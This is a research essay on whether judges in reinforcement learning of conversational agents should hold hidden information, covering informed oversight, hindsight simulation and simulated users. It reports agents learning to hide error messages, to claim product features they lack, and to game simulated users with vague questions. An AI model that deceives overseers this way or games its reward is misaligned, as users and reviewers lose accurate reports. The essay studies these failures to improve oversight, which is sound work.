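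Because the label depends on the assistant's action, it would not be valid in a baseline. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it changes the training signal, and they limit its weight so that the outcome still dominates. In the ask-or-guess example, the label would favour asking, because a question that draws out the goal gets +1 every time, while a guess would get +1 or −1 depending on luck.

Compared with training on outcomes alone, the method raised the average success rate across nine customer-service tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came from two tests about telephone service, without which the gains shrink to 2.7 and 0.4 points. The effect on the telephone tests seems to come from the labels' meaning, since it disappeared in the smaller model when Zhao and colleagues randomised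 which labels were positive.

Other researchers have improved critics that receive no hidden information. *VETTA* (2026) combines one advantage for each turn with smaller corrections for the tokens inside it. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it solved 84.9% of the test cases with a reward only at the end, more than any method it was compared with. But Sokoban doesn't require the agent to discover what a user wants, so the result doesn't show how well such a critic would estimate the value of a clarifying question.

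## Whether a judge should know more than the agent it judges

SWEET-RL's scorer has the finished program, and the judge in the image-description experiment has a list of the details the user wants. The case for giving a judge such information rests on five claims:

1. A judge that lacks facts the agent has will reward whatever looks good.
2. The judge's hidden record says what the user wants.
3. The agent could have found out the hidden fact.
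4. The hidden fact influences the agent only through the judge's scores.
5. Simulated users answer as people do.

The evidence for claim 1 is strong. The other claims are true only for some tasks, and where one is false, an informed judge can teach the wrong behaviour.

### Judges that know less than the agent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. An agent learns to get high scores from a judge, which may be more capable than the agent and still lack a fact about the particular action it is scoring. Suppose an agent has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed only that one picture, but the judge might have to search through every existing picture to detect the copying.

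Arbital's *Informed oversight* states when such scores are safe to train on. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of action $y$ and $\hat U(y)$ the judge's score. The score has to be an efficient estimate of the value relative to the agent, which means that nothing the agent knows could improve on it. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat U(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[U(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}\right]$$

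The action with the highest expected score is then also the one with the highest expected value, as far as the agent can tell.

This doesn't strictly require the judge to know more than the agent. In the ask-or-guess example, a judge that doesn't know the user's goal meets the condition if it gives every guess 0.5, the probability that the guess is right. A judge that gives full marks to any plausible result fails, because its score for a guess is predictably 0.5 too high. So the judge needs the relevant facts that the agent has and an accurate sense of the probabilities. Knowing the goal makes judging easier, because comparing a result with a goal is simpler than estimating how likely a guess was to be right.

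### Hidden error messages

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed human judges who observe only part of what an agent does. In their model, the agent has access to the full state. A person receives only some observations $o$, forms a belief $b_H(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, and prefers the episode with the higher expected return under that belief. Training on these preferences maximizes

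$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_s b_H(s \mid o)\,G(s)\right]$$

where $s$ is a possible course of events and $G(s)$ its true return. This measures how good the agent's work looks to the person, which can differ from how good it is.

In the main example, an agent installs software while a person reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

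An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose installation fails half the time. A working installation is worth 2, skipping installation is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because nobody knows to repair it. When the log is silent, the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values a silent log at −0.2.

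| What the agent does | True average value | Average value according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.2 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and would do so whenever the person's suspicion was below 50%. The person's 10% suspicion may have been accurate before training, when the agent rarely hid anything, but training made it wrong. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's current policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

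They name this failure deceptive inflation. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value to make its work visible. For example, if the person suspects that a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when no policy both looks best and is truly best, provided that each state always produces the same observation. Their analysis also covers DPO.

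In four toy cases, Lang and colleagues tried to correct for what the person can't observe by building the person's beliefs into the learning method. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three, one of which they attribute to luck. The correction has a limit because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no analysis of the person's choices can reveal how much they would mind the suppression.

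*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes a more ordinary cause of the same problem: human evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did. In that case the missing facts exist, and the judge could learn them with enough effort.

### A bigger penalty instead of more information

One alternative is to keep the poorly informed judge and increase the penalty for the violations it detects. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes finding any method that detects forbidden actions with nonzero probability, then making the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain.

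In the ask-or-guess example, suppose the judge catches only 1% of wrong guesses, gives those a reward of $-P$, and gives everything else full marks. A guess then earns $1 - 0.005(1+P)$ on average, which drops below the 0.9 for asking once $P$ exceeds 19. In theory, then, a large enough penalty makes asking the better choice even if the judge rarely catches a wrong guess.

Using a large penalty to make up for a judge that rarely catches guesses would be fragile in practice. In a group of eight guesses, there is a 96% chance that the judge catches none, so guessing nearly always looks better than asking. GRPO would also cancel most of the penalty, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight gets a huge penalty and the others score about the same, its advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 19 or 1,900. And if the judge wrongly flags right answers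 as often as it catches wrong ones, no penalty helps, because it affects asking and guessing equally. A judge with better information avoids these problems.

### Judging after the outcome

A judge can also become better informed by waiting. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant has a table of each product's features, and the user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The user can't see the table and has to ask about the features. After the conversation, the user chooses one of three products or buys nothing.

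The utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one has a utility of 1.

When a simulated user rated the assistant at the end of the conversation, training steadily raised the ratings while true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation instead uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and the simulated user rates the assistant only after learning whether the product met the requirement.

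Liang and colleagues then compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter assistant in a study with 200 people:

| Average result with real users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

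This is the best evidence for claim 1. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a judge who saw only the conversation couldn't have told the good assistant from the bad one. The task was convenient, though, because each participant received a clear requirement, the assistants' answers were written in advance, and the outcome was available immediately.

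Unlike a baseline critic, a judge can use the outcome, because it is meant to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

A simulated outcome can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort it as long as the simulator's input excludes the conversation, since nothing the assistant writes can then affect the simulator's beliefs. That is an advantage over a persuadable user, but the simulator's errors can still do harm. For example, if the simulator assumed that every expensive television had 8K resolution, the assistant would get good ratings for recommending expensive televisions.

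### When the record is not what the user wants

A judge that relies on a record of the user's goal can be only as accurate as that record, which is adequate for some tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train on customer-service tasks where a typical goal is to exchange black size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Their derivation assumes that the goal is fixed before the assistant asks anything, which is reasonable for this kind of exchange.

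It is less reasonable for someone planning a holiday. They may ask for a beach, learn from the assistant that the flight takes 14 hours, and decide they would prefer the mountains. The record still lists the beach. Suppose one user in five changes their mind like this, and asking lowers the score by 0.1 as before. A judge with the original record gives an average of 0.7 to an assistant that follows its users' new wishes and 0.9 to one that holds them to their first idea, so training would teach the assistant to ignore changes of mind. Zhao and colleagues' turn labels have a similar bias, because they penalize the assistant when the user's goal changes.

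One remedy is to record the user's reasons instead of the result they first asked for. A record such as "no more than five hours' travel, likes walking, has a small budget" remains correct when the destination changes. The utility in the shopping experiment works roughly like this, since it depends on the requirement and the price rather than on a particular product.

Another remedy is to score the assistant by the user's final opinion. This allows for changes of mind, but it also lets the assistant raise its score by talking users into goals that are easy to satisfy. Scoring against a fixed record of the user's goals prevents this manipulation, but it penalizes the assistant when a user honestly changes their mind. A compromise might be a simulated user that changes its goal only for reasons written in its record, such as the length of a flight.

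Records can also contain more than the user cares about. A detailed description of a photograph includes the colour of the sky, and a judge will deduct points if the assistant never asks about it. Importance weights like those of Pranav M R and colleagues only partly fix this, because a language model assigned them and the user may have had no opinion about the sky.

I expect informed judges to work best for errands, where the user could have written down the whole goal in advance, and worst for advice and creative work.

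### Facts the agent could not have discovered

Sometimes the assistant has no way to find out the hidden fact. In a version of the ask-or-guess example where the assistant can decline but cannot ask, declining earns 0, a right guess earns 1, and a wrong guess earns 0. Guessing is then never worse than declining, however unlikely the guess is to be right, so even a perfectly informed judge trains the assistant to guess confidently.

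A penalty for wrong guesses fixes this. If a wrong guess costs $c$, guessing is better than declining only when the probability of being right exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the penalty for an unsuitable purchase in the shopping experiment, the assistant should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. With $c = 9$, it should be more than 90% sure. The penalty therefore has to reflect how harmful a mistake would be, which the judge can't learn from the hidden fact.

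A standard the assistant cannot reach does damage only when engineers use the scores in certain ways. If the judge in the original example subtracts what an assistant with access to the goal would have earned, every score falls by 1 and asking still scores higher on average than guessing. But if engineers fine-tune the assistant only on conversations that earned the full reward of 1, they keep only lucky guesses, because asking never earns more than 0.9. Ranking replies by their scores has a similar weakness, as the SWEET-RL calculation showed.

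The alternative is to score each action against what the agent could have known. The judge averages the reward over all the goals that fit the history:

| First action | Score using the user's actual goal | Score averaged over goals that fit the history |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guess | 1 or 0, equally often | 0.5 every time |

Scoring with the user's actual goal and averaging scores over the possible goals give the same result on average, so a policy gradient learns to ask with either method. Averaging over goals also removes the luck from individual scores, which makes them safe for ranking and filtering. But it requires a list of the possible goals and their probabilities. If the judge wrongly estimates that 95% of users want A, it scores guessing A at 0.95, above asking. A judge with the actual goal doesn't need such estimates, because training already averages over its mix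 of users. Engineers should probably use the actual goal when the algorithm averages the scores, and average over goals when they rank or filter.

They can also remove tasks whose hidden facts the agent cannot discover. In a conversation, this means checking that the simulated user has the fact and will reveal it. SWE-bench tasks whose hidden tests required an exact wording would fail such a check.

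Giving the judge less information wouldn't remove luck from the scores either. Lang and colleagues show that an agent with a poorly informed judge learns to "hide bad luck" and to spend effort revealing good luck.

### Secrets that leak through the user's answers

A judge with privileged information gives the agent only a number, whereas a teacher's text can reveal the hints it was based on. But the judge is rarely the only component with access to this information. The simulated user also has it and can leak it, because its answers are added directly to the agent's history.

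Deng and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to watch another agent handle retail orders and ask the user a question when something important was missing. The reward is the information gained about the hidden goal $g$, a text of $L$ tokens:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(g \mid h, \text{question}, \text{answer}) - \log P(g \mid h)\right]$$

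The clarifier's own model computes these probabilities. In one conversation, asking how the customer wanted to pay revealed the gift card number and earned 0.65. Asking the customer again to confirm the exchange earned −0.05. InfoPO's information gain, by contrast, doesn't use the goal.

In early experiments, the simulated user had instructions to cooperate and reveal its goal gradually. It treated questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part. The clarifier soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. These questions earned high rewards in training, but Deng and colleagues report that they didn't work in more complex situations, where the clarifier had to ask about a specific requirement.

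In the ask-or-guess example, a vague question that always draws out the goal in training gets a reward of 0.9, the same as a precise one, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the precise one. If only 30% of real users respond to the vague question with their goal, and the assistant guesses for the rest, the average reward for asking it falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.55, while a precise question still gets 0.9.

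Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by training with a stricter simulated user, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." They tested the clarifier with the original, cooperative one:

| Clarifier | Average success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to please a judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
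| Trained on information gain, strict user | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at once | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked far fewer questions and came close to the result with the full goal, which left little room for improvement. When four other agents were included, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one. These are small gains on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The results don't include a clarifier trained with the cooperative user, so they don't show how much the stricter user helped.

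The judge was accurate throughout, since the vague questions did draw out the goal. The simulated user failed, and the overly full answers in Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment were a milder case of the same failure.

An agent can also learn a secret from its scores if it gets enough attempts. Suppose each opening message in the training data comes with only one goal. After many attempts at the same message, the assistant can memorize that this wording means goal A and score 1 without asking. Small datasets make this more likely, and informed critics may speed it up, as the early overfitting in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* suggests. Engineers can prevent it by pairing each opening message with several different goals.

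### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Scores can also carry information unrelated to the task. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to write lists of invented words or plain numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, either prompted ("You love elephants") or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. The student model saw none of the judge's text and learned with GRPO from its own lists and their scores.

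For each run, Kim and Choi trained a second student from the same starting point with a judge that preferred a different animal. They then compared how strongly the two students favoured each animal when asked about their preferences. They excluded two of the 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals because too few lists followed the format. In 17 of the other 46, the students had clearly moved towards their own judge's animal, and six of those 17 used lists of only numbers.

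To check the cause, the researchers scored every list with both judges and removed only the difference between the two scores. The student then stopped picking up the preference, although training changed its behaviour as much as before. The preference passes through small accidental habits in the judge's scoring. For example, a judge that prefers an animal gives slightly higher scores to invented words that share letters with the animal's name, and some animal prompts make a judge favour larger numbers.

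The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and only two combinations showed even weak evidence that the students named a different animal in their own answers. Kim and Choi also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, four of twelve combinations had moved toward the judge's preference and two had moved away from it. The largest shifts in the students' implied choices were about one percentage point.

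It is unclear how far this applies to the judges described earlier. A judge that checks whether a description mentions a blue sky leaves much less room for accidental habits than one whose score is the log-probability of a whole text. The trait was also the same in every score, so its effect could build up over thousands of lists, whereas a user's goal changes from one conversation to the next. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the agent, even a larger one from the same family. That is a reason to use different models for the two, though small effects may have gone undetected.

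### Simulated users and real people

The stricter simulated user fixed one problem, but real people sometimes answer "Anything else?" with something useful. How strict the simulated user should be depends on how people behave, and simulations are not reliable evidence of that.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often agents succeeded with simulated users and with people in the United States. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where they succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, they succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The errors go in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. An assistant trained in such a simulation would get no reward on some tasks it could do for people and too much reward on others.

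Simulated users also tend to behave too sensibly. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that they often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in an idealized way. Real people disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, but some of the simulated users disclosed less. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) studied where users first click on a page. When a label closely matched the task's wording, the language model predicted the designer's intention better than it predicted people's behavior.

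That last result is especially worrying for training with hidden records, because the simulated user, the record and the judge often come from similar language models. They may agree on what a request means when a real person would disagree, and the assistant would then do well in simulated tests but still misunderstand people.

The trial with 76 people is encouraging, but it covered only one task. A convincing case for informed judges would need tests on several kinds of task: errands with fixed goals, advice where people change their minds, and creative work where they don't yet know what they want. On each, researchers would compare an assistant trained with an informed judge, one trained the same way with a judge that sees only the conversation, and a well-prompted assistant without extra training. Users with goals of their own would rate the result after living with it for a while. The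 training runs should also vary how forthcoming the simulated user is, to test whether the benefit depends on it.

Such a study would be large but possible. Detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 390 conversations per assistant for each kind of task, so three assistants and three kinds of task would need about 3,500.

### Work that nobody can check

All of these methods assume that someone has the hidden information. The user knows the goal, the dataset contains the answer, or the shopper finds out whether the television has 8K resolution. For some work that people would like AI to do, there may be no record of this information.

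*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research on making AI safe, training pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some of their solutions may rest on arguments people can't evaluate. This is the informed oversight problem again, but without a better-informed judge. The paper's leading candidates for a solution are generalisation, where agents learn on tasks people can check and carry the behaviour over to tasks people can't, and scalable oversight, which seeks ways to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. It expects both to face new difficulties in this setting.

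Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent wrongly concludes that a new AI system is safe, the judge may learn of the mistake only after people have started using the system.
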